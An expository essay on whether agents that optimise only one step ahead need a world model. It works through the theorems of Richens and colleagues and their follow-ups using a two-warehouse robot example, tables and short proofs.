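# Myopic agents and world models: does planning only one step ahead remove the need to predict the environment?

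## Myopic agents, world models and what it means to need one

A myopic agent is a decision-making system whose objective counts only the outcome of its next action. A world model is, roughly, a set of predictions about what each available action would do in each situation. Researchers in artificial intelligence, control theory and psychology have disagreed for decades about whether capable behaviour requires such a model. Myopic agents seem the least likely to need one, because later outcomes don't affect their score.

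Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent competent at a wide enough range of long tasks must have learned a world model, but an agent optimal at one-step goals need not have. One might expect the one-step agent to need the entire model too, because it still has to pick an action by its likely result, and the standard world model consists only of one-step predictions, which a planner can chain together to simulate longer stretches. What these results imply depends on what "one-step" covers and what it means to "need" a model, and writers in this field use both words loosely.

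### Brooks and the case against internal models

The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in the 1940s that people build "small-scale models" of reality and use them to anticipate events. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) begin their survey of the meanings of "world model" with his proposal in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*. Similarly, the software in early mobile robots built a model of the room, planned a path around the obstacles and kept revising its estimate of where everything stood.

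Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought it a mistake to give robots a central model of the world. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) described robots made of many parallel "activity producers", each connected directly to the world through perception and action, with no shared central description. The research programme's slogan was that the world is its own best model. A robot that can look again has little reason to keep an internal copy, which takes computation to maintain and goes out of date.

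Herbert, a robot from Brooks's laboratory, took the idea a long way. Its task was to wander through offices, find a soda can, pick it up and carry it back to where it had started. The designers let it keep no internal state for longer than three seconds, and the modules that produced its behaviours sent each other no messages. When one module had driven the robot up to a can, it did not notify the arm. The arm's controller monitored the wheels, and once they had stopped turning it began to reach. The hand closed whenever something interrupted an infrared beam between the fingers, so a person could simply give Herbert a can and the rest of the routine would follow. To an onlooker Herbert appeared to plan routes and build maps. It did neither. (Brooks's objection was to a central, general-purpose model more than to every internal trace of the surroundings: another robot from the laboratory,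 Toto, did build a map of landmarks and used it to get about.)

The philosopher and cognitive scientist David Kirsh replied in the same journal volume. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, granted that a surprising amount of activity can run on perception alone, but argued that this works only when the cues in view are enough to determine the choice and the actions they prompt have no irreversibly bad later effects. A jigsaw meets both conditions, because the player can see from the gap whether a piece fits, and a correctly placed piece never spoils a later one. Making tea for guests does not, because the host has to count cups and biscuits beforehand, and how to stack the tray depends on what is still to go on it and on the route to the parlour. Kirsh's other examples of activities that need more than perception were dealing with people, whose behaviour one has to predict,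 and taking precautions against dangers that are out of sight.

Kirsh was defending the use of concepts, which are broader than a table of action outcomes, but his two conditions apply to such a table too. A myopic objective makes the condition about later effects irrelevant, because a myopic agent can get permanently stuck without lowering its score. The remaining question is whether an agent needs a world model to meet the condition about immediate cues.

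Attempts to prove that control does require a model go back at least to 1970, when Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens and colleagues argue that the theorem shows only that, under several strong assumptions, the best regulator follows a deterministic rule. That rule could assign the same action to every state, like a thermostat stuck on "heat", which few people would call a model of the house. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, makes a related complaint about classical control theory, whose results show that an engineer *can* build an optimal controller from a world model, but not whether the engineer needs one. Practical results have not settled the question either. Richens and colleagues count it in Brooks's favour that large systems with no built-in model now learn to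 handle a wide range of tasks, but they also cite growing evidence that such systems form models anyway.

### A robot in two warehouses

The theorems concern a simple mathematical setting, which a small example can introduce. A robot in a warehouse aisle can go left or right. Either way, it ends up at the shelf, at the dock or stuck, and from any of these it can always return to the aisle. The aisle, the shelf, the dock and being stuck are the *states*, and going left and going right are the *actions*. The outcome is random, and the probabilities differ between two warehouses.

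| Warehouse | Action from the aisle | Shelf | Dock | Stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Left | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| A | Right | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| B | Left | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| B | Right | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.93 |

These rows are the part of each warehouse's *transition function* that concerns the aisle. The function, P(s'|s,a), gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s'. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier (the Markov property). Richens and colleagues also assume that there are finitely many states and at least two actions, that the agent observes its state fully, that the probabilities stay fixed over time, and that every state is reachable from every other. The robot can return to the aisle so that the example meets the reachability condition.

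A *world model* is an approximation of the transition function in which no entry is wrong by more than some bound ε. The model is exact if ε = 0, while a bound of ε = 1 guarantees nothing about its accuracy, since two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. In the warehouse example, the chance of getting stuck after going right is 0.10 in A and 0.93 in B, so a single estimate for both must be wrong by at least 0.415 for one of them.

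This is the usual sense in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from reward, and it is narrower than common usage. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (October 2026), Zhu still found the phrase "world model" "surprisingly ambiguous", since people apply it to video generators and learned simulators as well as to models of dynamics. Zhu defines it broadly to include any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics. Li and colleagues say a network contains a world model if a simple function can read a simplified picture of the world's current state from the network's internal activity, and they leave the effects of actions to future work. For the robot, that would be a record of where it is, with nothing about where "left" leads. Such a map of states alone is not a world model in the sense of the theorems.

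The definitions also differ in the other direction. Li and colleagues imagine a program that predicts the next tic-tac-toe board perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, and they think it unhelpful to say that the program has a model of the game. The same table would pass Richens and colleagues' test, because it accurately describes what each move does.

Two more definitions complete the setting. A *policy* is the rule that turns what the agent has observed, and its goal if it has one, into an action. A *reward* is a number that the agent receives after each step. The agent's objective is usually the expected value of the sum

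R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where the *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on reward one step later. Sutton and Barto, in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, call an agent with γ = 0 "myopic", because only R₁ survives in the sum. Richens and colleagues work with goals instead of rewards, such as being at the dock on the next step. For a single step the difference is cosmetic: pay the robot 1 for landing in the goal and 0 otherwise, and its expected reward equals its chance of success.

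A predictor of reward alone contains less information than a world model. If the shelf gives a reward of 1 and everywhere else gives 0, going left in warehouse A has an expected reward of 0.6. That figure doesn't determine how the remaining probability of 0.4 is split between reaching the dock and getting stuck.

### What "short horizon" can mean

People call a system myopic because of its objective, how far ahead it searches before acting, or how it was scored in training. A system can be myopic in any one of these ways without being myopic in the others.

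An exercise in Sutton and Barto's chapter helps to distinguish an agent's objective from its search by showing that changing the discount factor γ changes the objective. An agent at a junction can go left, which gives a reward of 1 at once and nothing on the way back, or right, which gives nothing at once and 2 on the way back. The choice then repeats without end. With γ = 0, left is worth 1 and right is worth 0. The two are equal at γ = 0.5, and right is better at γ = 0.9.

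The agent with γ = 0.9 can find the far-sighted answer by simulating a single step if it has a *value function*, a stored estimate of the total future reward obtainable from each state. It adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the state it would reach, which gives about 8.67 for left and 9.47 for right, so it goes right. Sutton and Barto state more generally that, with a correct value function, a one-step search picks actions that are optimal in the long run, because the stored values already account for later rewards. An agent that stores a value for each *action* in each state doesn't need to simulate even one step, and can act optimally without knowing anything about the environment's dynamics.

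*Planning depth*, the number of steps a system simulates before it acts, is therefore a poor guide to how far ahead its objective extends. Oliver Selfridge argued in 1956 that a chess program that judged positions well enough could mostly look one move ahead. Such a program would still be playing to win the game, so its objective would extend beyond its next move.

Scoring a system one step at a time during training does not by itself determine how much it learns about the world or what it ends up pursuing. Developers first train a language model, for example, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and score it on each token in turn. Zhu observes that nobody designed this objective to teach a system how environments behave, but text is full of actions and their consequences, so the model can learn about both. In the forum post *Open Problems with Myopia*, the AI safety researcher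 Evan Hubinger and a co-author distinguish myopic training from myopic cognition, and use "myopia" only for the latter.

The theorem on one-step goals applies to agents whose objective extends only one step ahead. It therefore doesn't cover a shallow search guided by long-range values. Without further argument, it also doesn't cover a system that is considered short-sighted only because its training scored single steps.

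### What "need" can mean

Someone who asks whether the warehouse robot needs a world model may be asking about its behaviour. In this sense, the robot's policy contains a world model if an observer who knew the robot was competent, and could check its choice for every goal, could work out the transition probabilities to within some useful error. This is an *implicit* world model, and the observer can find it without looking inside the robot. Richens and colleagues prove their theorems about world models in this sense. They state that a model in the policy does not show that the agent plans with it, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

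The observer's knowledge that the robot is competent matters a good deal here because, as Richens and colleagues point out, one can attribute beliefs and preferences even to an agent that acts at random, and it would be absurd to conclude the agent had learned them.

The claim that a system stores a world model is about its internals. Researchers look for stored information with probes, small functions (usually linear ones) that they train to read some feature of the environment from a network's internal activity. The probe has to be simple, because a complex enough one could do the modelling itself. An agent that has learned its surroundings well but plans badly may hold a model that no study of its policy would recover, and Richens and colleagues concede that probing might succeed in such a case where their own method fails. Herbert suggests that a system's behaviour can also depend on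 knowledge it does not store. Designers of such robots have to find dependable cues, which Kirsh ranked among their hardest problems. What Herbert's designers knew about offices and cans shaped its behaviour, but the robot did not store that knowledge as a set of predictions.

A network may also store a world model without using it. Li and colleagues describe a network that holds a world model in one part of its internal activity and computes its output entirely from another part. Researchers test whether a network uses what it stores by altering its internal activity. Li and colleagues give the example of a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, in which its makers found a single neuron that tracked the reviewer's mood. When they held the neuron at zero, the network produced negative text, and when they held it at one, it produced positive text. The network evidently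 used that information, but the information represented one feature of the writer, not the effects of actions. Planning with a world model is more demanding, because the system has to simulate the results of candidate actions and choose between them.

The word "need" then adds necessity to whichever of these claims is at issue. One successful agent without a model is enough to refute a claim of necessity, which can't be established by any number of successful agents that have models. Even where optimal behaviour does not require a model, having one may let an agent learn from fewer trials or take on a new goal without fresh practice.

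If the best policy for some set of tasks determines the transition function, then every agent that follows that policy carries that information, whatever its architecture. If the policy doesn't determine the transition function, an engineer could in principle build an optimal agent that neither stores nor uses a world model. A particular myopic agent might still have one, because a system can learn more than its objective rewards.

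## Why success at long tasks requires a world model

Richens and colleagues found a set of tasks for which good behaviour determines the transition function. In each task, the agent uses its first move to bet on how often an action will have a certain outcome over many attempts. An observer who varies the terms of the bet and notes when the agent switches sides can work out the probability of the outcome.

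### Goals, depth and failure rate

The environment has the same properties as in the warehouse example. The proof also assumes a deterministic policy, so the same history and goal always lead to the same action.

A simple goal is to reach one of a set of states (or state-action pairs) now, on the next step, or eventually, with no deadline. A *sequential goal* is an ordered list of simple goals, and its goal depth is the length of the list. An agent achieves a *composite goal* by completing any one of several sequential goals, and the composite goal's depth is that of the longest. In Richens and colleagues' example, a maintenance robot can either repair a broken machine through a fixed series of steps that must all succeed, or find an engineer and report the fault. Finding the engineer counts as one sub-goal, however long it takes.

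The agent has failure rate δ at depth n if, for every composite goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. If the best policy would get the machine repaired or reported 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 must succeed at least 60% of the time. This standard covers only performance, with no assumption about how the agent works inside or whether its preferences are coherent.

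Theorem 1 states that the policy of any such agent, for n greater than 1, determines an estimate p̂ of every transition probability p, with an error of at most

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The guarantee therefore gets tighter as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle deeper goals.

### How a first move reveals a probability

In warehouse A, going left from the aisle leads to the shelf with probability 0.6. Suppose an observer knows that the robot is competent but doesn't know this probability. The observer puts the robot at the dock and gives it a goal it can meet in two ways. Either way, the robot has to go left from the aisle ten times, returning to the aisle between attempts. If its first move from the dock is left, it succeeds when *at most* k of the ten attempts end at the shelf. If its first move is right, it succeeds when *more than* k of them do.

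After the first move, skill hardly matters. The robot can't influence where going left takes it. It can choose its route back to the aisle, but a sensible robot gets back with probability 1, because the goal has no deadline and the aisle is reachable from everywhere. Richens and colleagues prove this step by imagining an extra action that takes the agent straight back. Adding this action can't lower the best achievable chance of success, and it doesn't raise it either. The best chance of success therefore depends only on p and on which bet the robot has placed.

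The number of arrivals at the shelf follows the same binomial distribution as the number of heads in ten tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time.

| k | Chance of at most k arrivals | Chance of more than k | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.83 | Right |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.63 | Right |
| 6 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left |
| 7 | 0.83 | 0.17 | Left |

An optimal robot goes right for every k up to 5 and left from 6 onwards. The switch occurs at the median of the distribution, which is always close to its mean, 10p. If the robot has m attempts and switches at k, the observer estimates p as (k − ½)/m, which is 0.55 here. With a hundred attempts, the robot would switch at 60 and the estimate would be 0.595.

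A goal with ten attempts has depth 21. The first move is one sub-goal, and each attempt adds two. The agent must be in the aisle and go left, and then land at the shelf or somewhere else, as the sequence requires. In general, a goal with m attempts has depth 2m + 1.

The observer recovers the rest of the transition function by repeating the exercise for every combination of state, action and outcome. The chance of getting stuck after going right from the aisle, for example, is 0.10 in warehouse A and 0.93 in warehouse B. With ten attempts, an optimal robot switches at k = 1 in A and at k = 9 in B. At k = 5, a robot that used the policy from one warehouse in the other would almost certainly lose, so no single policy is competent in both.

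### Imperfect agents and rare outcomes

A robot that isn't optimal may choose the wrong side when the two chances are close. At k = 5, going left gives it a 0.37 chance instead of 0.63, which is 42% lower. At k = 6, the wrong choice lowers its chance by 38%. Any robot with a failure rate below 0.38 therefore switches where the optimal one does. With a failure rate of 0.5, the switch could come at 5, 6 or 7, so the estimate could be 0.45, 0.55 or 0.65.

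The general proof follows the same reasoning. Let X be the number of successes and k* the smallest k at which the agent bets on "at most k". Its choice there, together with its opposite choice one step earlier, implies that

P(X ≤ k*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) and P(X ≥ k*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ).

For an optimal agent both right-hand sides equal ½, and k* is a median. A larger δ lets k* drift away from the middle, but not so far that almost no probability lies beyond it. Chebyshev's inequality, a standard limit on how much probability can lie far from a mean, then gives

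|k* − mp| ≤ √( mp(1 − p)/(1 − δ) ).

Dividing by m turns this into a limit on the error of k*/m as an estimate of p, and writing m as (n − 1)/2 gives the bound in the theorem. For an optimal robot with ten attempts the bound is 0.155. (It applies to the estimate k*/m, which in this example happens to be exactly right. Subtracting the ½ is a refinement for agents that are close to optimal and make many attempts.)

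This method can miss rare outcomes. In warehouse B, going left reaches the shelf with probability 0.05, so ten attempts will most likely all fail. The optimal robot therefore bets on "at most k" even at k = 0, and the estimate is zero. It would make the same choices for any p up to about 0.067, so it can pursue these goals optimally without knowing whether reaching the shelf is unlikely or impossible. Richens and colleagues accept that agents with limited depth or reliability need only model the more common transitions.

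### Reading models out of trained agents

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering, with ten agents for each length. The simplified goals used streaks instead of counts. The agent chose between a run of successes and a run of failures, and the observer lengthened one run until the agent switched its choice. These are some of the average errors in the recovered probabilities.

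| Training steps | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 50 | Goal depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 5,000 | 0.082 | 0.048 | 0.044 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals barely helped with the agents that had explored for only 500 steps, presumably because those agents had little accurate knowledge to recover. Even the best-trained agents had tried each action in each state only about 100 times on average. An estimate of a 0.2 probability from 100 trials is typically off by about 0.03, which is roughly the error that remained, so most of that error probably reflects the agents' limited experience rather than a fault in the extraction.

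The procedure also worked better than the theorem could promise. At every training length and every depth, the agents failed completely at some goals, so their worst-case failure rate was 1 and the guarantee was empty. Low average failure was enough in practice. (Nayebi has since proved results that assume competence only on average.)

However, each of these agents had learned an explicit model by exploring and used it to plan. The extraction procedure recovered that model from the agent's choices alone, so the experiment is a fair test of the procedure, but the experiment doesn't show that an agent designed without a model would acquire one.

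*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows, Richens and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing that. Its agents were *model-free*, meaning they had no component that predicted the next state. For each of several goals, they learned the value of each action in each state, which is the future reward to expect after taking it. The researchers then searched for the transition function that best fitted those values, using the fact that an action's value should equal the expected reward on the next step plus the discounted value of the state the action leads to.

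With too few goals, this search can have many answers. In a maze with a single exit, a square's value depends only on its distance from the exit, so you can't tell from the values which of two equally distant squares a move leads to. Adding goals in other places makes it possible to tell the squares apart. In a small grid of four rooms, Letcher and colleagues recovered the dynamics almost perfectly from one goal when moves were deterministic. They used four goals when wind could push the agent off course, and 20 when the agent could be teleported. The better an agent performed, the more accurate the recovered model tended to be (rank correlation 0.98).

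They also recovered a model from an agent that had learned to move a simulated arm to given positions, and trained new policies entirely inside that model. Those policies were close to optimal at reaching given speeds, which the original agent had never practised. This fits a suggestion by Richens and colleagues that training on simple goals could give an agent enough knowledge of its world to take on quite different goals. But the original agent did not take on the new goals by itself, and the researchers had to extract its model and train on it.

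These results rely on the agents' internal value estimates, whereas Theorem 1 needs only their behaviour. They do show that training without a model can produce one. Some claims use "world model" more loosely. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, changed one feature at a time in scenes from the game Crafter and observed how a model-free agent's estimate of future reward changed. The agent had learned that rewards run out, what each achievement requires and what raises or lowers its health. This is knowledge of the game, but the researchers tested only a predictor of reward, not a world model in the theorem's sense.

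### Random choices, hidden states and simpler goals

Theorem 1 covers deterministic agents that can see which state they are in. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that randomise and to agents that can see only part of the state.

An agent can avoid committing itself by randomising. A robot that tosses a fair coin for its first move wins half the time, whatever k is. The best achievable chance of winning is at most 1, so the robot's failure rate is at most 0.5, yet an observer learns nothing about p from its choices. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below 0.5. The robot must then choose the better bet more often than the other whenever the gap between them is wide enough. The observer now needs to know how likely the robot is to make each move, and looks for the k at which the more likely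 move changes. The error bound is looser, at 0.33 instead of 0.155 for an optimal robot and ten attempts at p = 0.6.

The extension to hidden states is more surprising. Suppose the robot can't tell the aisle from the dock. After its first move, wandering at random is as good as any other plan, because the goals in the proof have no deadline and the robot will eventually have gone left from the aisle ten times without noticing. It therefore only has to choose its first move well, and the right choice still depends on p.

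Cifuentes calls this result somewhat counterintuitive and attributes it to the goals referring to the true states, which the agent may be unable to recognise. If goals referred to the agent's observations instead, and every state looked the same, all policies would do equally well and one could learn nothing about p from any of them. A penalty for taking a long time might also undo the result, because aimless wandering would no longer be optimal.

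Finally, Cifuentes simplified the goals. Written out in full, the goal "at most six of ten" lists 848 sequences of successes and failures. Cifuentes proved that it is enough to have the agent choose between a streak of successes and a streak of failures, as in the experiment with 20 states. In warehouse A, the chance of missing the shelf ten times in a row is about 1.05 in 10,000. Reaching it 17 times in a row is more likely (1.69 in 10,000), and reaching it 18 times in a row is slightly less likely (1.02 in 10,000). An optimal robot would therefore choose the streak of successes when it is 17 long and the streak of failures when the alternative is 18 successes, which places p between 0.591 and 0.601. This estimate is very precise, but it depends on the robot choosing well between two tasks when it would almost certainly fail at either.

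### How much competence the theorem assumes

The theorem requires competence at every composite goal up to depth n, but its proof uses only about n goals for each transition. The proof therefore needs a weaker assumption than the theorem states, but it also shows how closely the tasks resemble direct questions about the transition function. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) says that this class of goals "feels unnatural" and asks how much a policy reveals if it is optimal for one ordinary reward function.

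If all transition functions are equally likely beforehand, the answer in bits is exactly the number of states times the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions. For a warehouse with four states and two actions, that is four bits, equivalent to one yes-or-no answer per state, whereas specifying the warehouse's transition function takes 24 separate probabilities. The figure is the same for finite and infinite horizons, as long as the reward isn't constant. A long horizon alone therefore doesn't require an agent to contain a world model. Theorem 1 depends on the variety of the goals as well as their depth.

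Even a capable agent may struggle to keep its failure rate low across all deep goals. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that an imperfect agent with no memory must eventually exceed any fixed limit on that rate as goals get deeper. If it falls 10% short of the best achievable chance on some goal, then over seven repetitions it will be less than half as likely to succeed as the best agent, since 0.9⁷ is about 0.48. The argument assumes that the agent handles each repetition just as it handles the goal alone, but an agent that receives the whole list of sub-goals in advance might not. The argument also concerns unlimited depth, so it doesn't contradict a theorem about a fixed depth, but it suggests that few real agents will satisfy the theorem's condition for large n.

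Lu and colleagues address this problem by certifying one transition at a time. They prove that an agent competent at the goals for a particular transition must have that transition's probability roughly right, even if its estimates for other transitions are poor. In a maze of 625 states, they tested agents that planned with incomplete learned models. The agents reliably fetched a key and opened a door when the researchers placed these at certified transitions, but often got stuck in loops when a pen and paper were at transitions that had failed certification. An agent that can do most of what its users want may accurately model only a few important transitions.

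### From "recoverable" to "learned"

Richens and colleagues conclude from their theorem that a competent agent must have *learned* a model, but the proof establishes only that the agent has an implicit one. Inferring that the model was learned is reasonable in most cases. A robot that is competent in warehouse A has to behave differently from one that is competent in warehouse B, so unless it was very lucky, information about the warehouse must have shaped its policy.

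The robot need not have learned that information itself. A designer who had measured the aisle could give it a table of first moves, with entries such as "shelf after left, ten attempts: right up to k = 5, then left". The table contains no probabilities and the robot makes no predictions, yet an observer would still arrive at 0.55. By the behavioural definition, this robot has an implicit world model. The table does contain the information, in a coarse and unusual format, so anyone who finds this conclusion absurd is objecting to the definition.

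Cifuentes's result for hidden states further separates containing a model from learning one. If every state looks the same, a robot can't learn p from its observations, however long it wanders, but an optimal robot would still contain that information. The theorem therefore describes competent agents but doesn't show that any learning process can produce one.

The observer also needs independent evidence that the agent is competent, because the extraction procedure returns a number for any deterministic policy. A faulty robot that always switched at k = 3 would yield an estimate of 0.25 for every transition in the warehouse. Lu and colleagues proved that whenever an agent performs badly on a set of goals, its behaviour would count as competent under some false transition function. To rule this out, an observer has to compare the agent's success with the best achievable, which requires some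 prior knowledge of the environment. The certification procedure from Lu and colleagues takes the true probability, or a good estimate of it, as an input.

Richens and colleagues discuss one way around the problem: assuming that the agent does nearly as well as possible *according to its own beliefs*. The same procedure then recovers those beliefs, whether or not they are true. But this version assumes that the agent has a model, so it can't be used to argue that agents need one.

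An agent's policy can't reveal, even in principle, whether the agent uses its world model. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) compares controllers that go directly from observation to action with controllers that first predict a future and then infer an action from it. For every controller that predicts first, there is a direct one that produces the same behaviour with the same probabilities, so an observer who queried both would extract the same transition function from each.

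### The claim that there is no model-free path

Richens and colleagues argue under the heading "No model-free path to general agents" that developers may as well learn a world model explicitly. People often choose model-free methods to avoid the difficulty of modelling a complicated world, but this reason disappears if every general agent ends up with a model anyway. An explicit model also makes planning, inspection and safety checks easier. The conference poster for *General agents need world models*, by Richens, Abel and colleagues, has the bolder heading "No model-free path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). In the paper's lay summary, they wrote that there is "no capability without understanding".

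The claim is right if it means that any agent competent at all of these goals must contain the information in a world model. But model-free training can still produce such an agent. "Model-free" usually describes a method with no component for predicting the next state, and the theorem doesn't rule out such methods. Letcher and colleagues' agents learned this way, and world models could still be recovered from them. The theorem doesn't address whether learning the model explicitly is easier, which depends on data, computation and engineering.

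"Understanding" is also too strong a word for what the proof shows. The lay summary compares an agent's model to the mental model of the board, the moves and the opponent that a person needs to play chess. The robot with a table of first moves satisfies the theorem without any such mental model.

A more secure consequence is that becoming competent at the whole range of deep goals in an environment is at least as hard as learning its transition function, whatever the method. Richens and colleagues infer that where the dynamics are too complex or too poorly observed to learn, no one can guarantee that an agent will generalise to long tasks, and the agent will have to keep learning. It could still do well there at a narrower set of tasks, and it would have to model less of the world if those tasks depended on fewer transitions.

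## Why success at one-step goals does not

Theorem 1 guarantees nothing at goal depth 1, because its error bound there involves dividing by zero. Richens and colleagues considered that agents that care only about immediate outcomes might not need a world model, or that the theorem might fail to cover them. Their Theorem 2 confirms the first explanation for one class of goals by showing that an agent can be optimal at all of them without its policy containing a world model.

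### What Theorem 2 states

A *myopic goal* is to be in one of a chosen set of states immediately after the first action. For the warehouse robot, "be at the dock on the next step" and "be at the shelf or the dock on the next step" are both myopic goals. "Reach the dock eventually" also has depth 1 but is not myopic, so neither theorem establishes what an agent needs for a single distant goal. An *optimal myopic agent* has the best achievable chance of success at every myopic goal, wherever it starts.

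Theorem 2 states that a myopic agent's policy gives only trivial bounds (ε = 1) on the transition probabilities. Whatever the policy is, each transition could still have any probability from 0 to 1. An observer who always guesses 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5, but that guess doesn't depend on the policy.

Theorem 2 assumes the same general conditions on the environment as Theorem 1, and the observer knows only these conditions. The conclusion also holds for agents that are near-optimal at myopic goals, because their behaviour rules out even fewer environments than optimal behaviour does.

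### The proof

The proof first reduces every myopic goal to a set of target states. A composite goal such as "the shelf next, or the dock next" reduces to one set containing both the shelf and the dock. A goal can also specify what the agent should do on arrival, but the agent controls that, so only the state it reaches is uncertain.

The chance of achieving the goal is then the chance that the first action leads into the target set. For a state s and a target set Y, an optimal agent takes the action

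a*(s, Y) = the action a with the highest P(s' ∈ Y | s, a).

An agent can therefore act optimally using a table that lists a best action, but no probabilities, for each combination of state and target set.

The last step uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every action is then equally good for every target set, so any table is optimal, whatever the shared probabilities are. The robot could use the same table whether left and right both reach the shelf 5% of the time or both reach it 95% of the time. (The reachability condition excludes a few extreme values, since a state can't always lead back to itself, but values arbitrarily close to these remain possible.) Every table is therefore compatible with practically any value of any given transition probability. Since the policy depends only on the table, no procedure can use the policy to narrow the range.

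The goals in the proof of Theorem 1 avoid this problem because they compare the probability of one outcome with an adjustable threshold, k. For a myopic goal, the right action depends only on which action is more likely to reach the target set. The observer can change the target set, but can't use it to compare either action's probability of success with a fixed number.

### The same result without ties

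The environment in the last step is unusual because nothing the agent does there makes any difference. Nayebi excludes such environments by assuming that at least two actions differ in their effects somewhere. Harwood and colleagues proved that if all transition functions are equally likely, the chance of drawing one with tied optimal policies is zero. This holds even for a reward that counts only the next step, provided the agent might start in any state. Theorem 2 might therefore seem to depend on a technicality.

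The two warehouses show that success at one-step goals does not require a world model. This comparison and the general argument after it are not part of Richens and colleagues' proof. From the aisle, the robot can end up at the shelf, at the dock or stuck, so there are six sets of target outcomes that it is neither certain to reach nor certain to miss.

| Target on the next step | A: left | A: right | B: left | B: right | Best in both |
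|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | Left |
| Dock | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.06 | Right |
| Stuck | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.93 | Left |
| Shelf or dock | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.07 | Right |
| Shelf or stuck | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.94 | Left |
| Dock or stuck | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.99 | Right |

The best action is always the same in both warehouses, with no ties, so if the warehouses are otherwise identical, one policy is optimal in both. But going left reaches the shelf 60% of the time in A and only 5% of the time in B. We can learn from the policy that left is the better way to the shelf, but not whether the robot is likely to get there.

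The two warehouses match because every difference between left and right in B is one tenth of the corresponding difference in A. In A, the differences (left minus right) are +0.4 for the shelf, −0.5 for the dock and +0.1 for getting stuck. In B, they are +0.04, −0.05 and +0.01. Shrinking all the differences by the same factor never changes which action is better.

One can do something similar to any environment. Suppose that the environment responds normally with probability λ, and otherwise picks the next state by a rule Q that ignores the action:

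P_new(s'|s,a) = λP(s'|s,a) + (1 − λ)Q(s'|s).

For any target set, Q adds the same amount to every action's chance of success, so the ranking of actions stays the same as long as λ is above zero. Every transition that was possible before is still possible, so every state remains reachable. A small enough λ and a suitable Q can give any single transition any probability strictly between 0 and 1. The optimal myopic policy therefore gives no useful bound on a transition probability, even if the observer knows that actions matter and that there are no ties.

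Nayebi proved a related result about bets. In one example, a hidden coin determines whether an agent will see an endless run of 0s or of 1s, and the probability of 0s is r, which is above one half. The agent has to bet for or against various events. For each event, the single best bet is the same whether r is 0.51 or 0.99. An observer can tell from the agent's bets which run is more likely, but not by how much, unless the observer can also offer bets at different known odds.

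### Published responses and an apparent conflict

Follow-up papers, including the one by Cifuentes, have mostly extended Theorem 1. For example, *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, by Goyal and Yadav, covers environments with hidden states, which the observer can reset to question the agent repeatedly from the same point.

Nayebi writes that "purely myopic goals" do not require accurate world modelling. This claim concerns a different kind of task from Theorem 2, though the two sound similar. Nayebi's n counts attempts at a transition, and he calls the n = 1 case myopic. In that case, the agent places its bet with its first move, then has as long as it likes to reach the right state and make one attempt. Richens and colleagues would assign this goal a depth of 3.

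An observer can also learn more from an optimal bet than from the policy of an optimal myopic agent. A robot that bets optimally on whether one left turn will end at the shelf bets yes in warehouse A, where the chance is 0.60, and no in warehouse B, where it is 0.05. An observer can therefore tell from the bet whether the probability is above or below one half. Nayebi is right that this falls well short of an accurate model.

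Theorem 2 is also compatible with a classic result in decision theory. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms of rationality, they determine a unique set of probabilities. Results of this kind typically concern one-off choices. Richens and colleagues point out that Savage's method needs a preference order over all actions, whereas a policy gives only the most preferred one. If a robot can only go left or right, its policy already gives the full order. But Savage's agent also ranks every conceivable bet on every event, which lets us compare an outcome with known odds. Even then, the resulting probabilities describe the agent's behavior and need not match the environment.

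### What the policy still reveals

The policy doesn't bound any single probability, but it does restrict which combinations of probabilities are possible, because the action it chooses must be at least as likely to reach the goal as any other. (This and the remaining limits are inferences from the theorem and its proof, not published criticisms.) Suppose an observer of the warehouse robot learns from another source that going left reaches the shelf 5% of the time. Since the robot goes left when asked to reach the shelf, going right must reach it at most 5% of the time.

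With two actions, the better action for a target set is the worse one for the opposite set, so the robot's answers for "shelf" and "dock or stuck" must differ unless there is a tie. Of the 64 ways to fill in the last column of the table above, only six can occur without ties. If the observer initially considers every split between the three outcomes equally likely, learning which of the six applies provides about 2.6 bits of information, compared with Harwood and colleagues' figure of one bit per state for a single reward.

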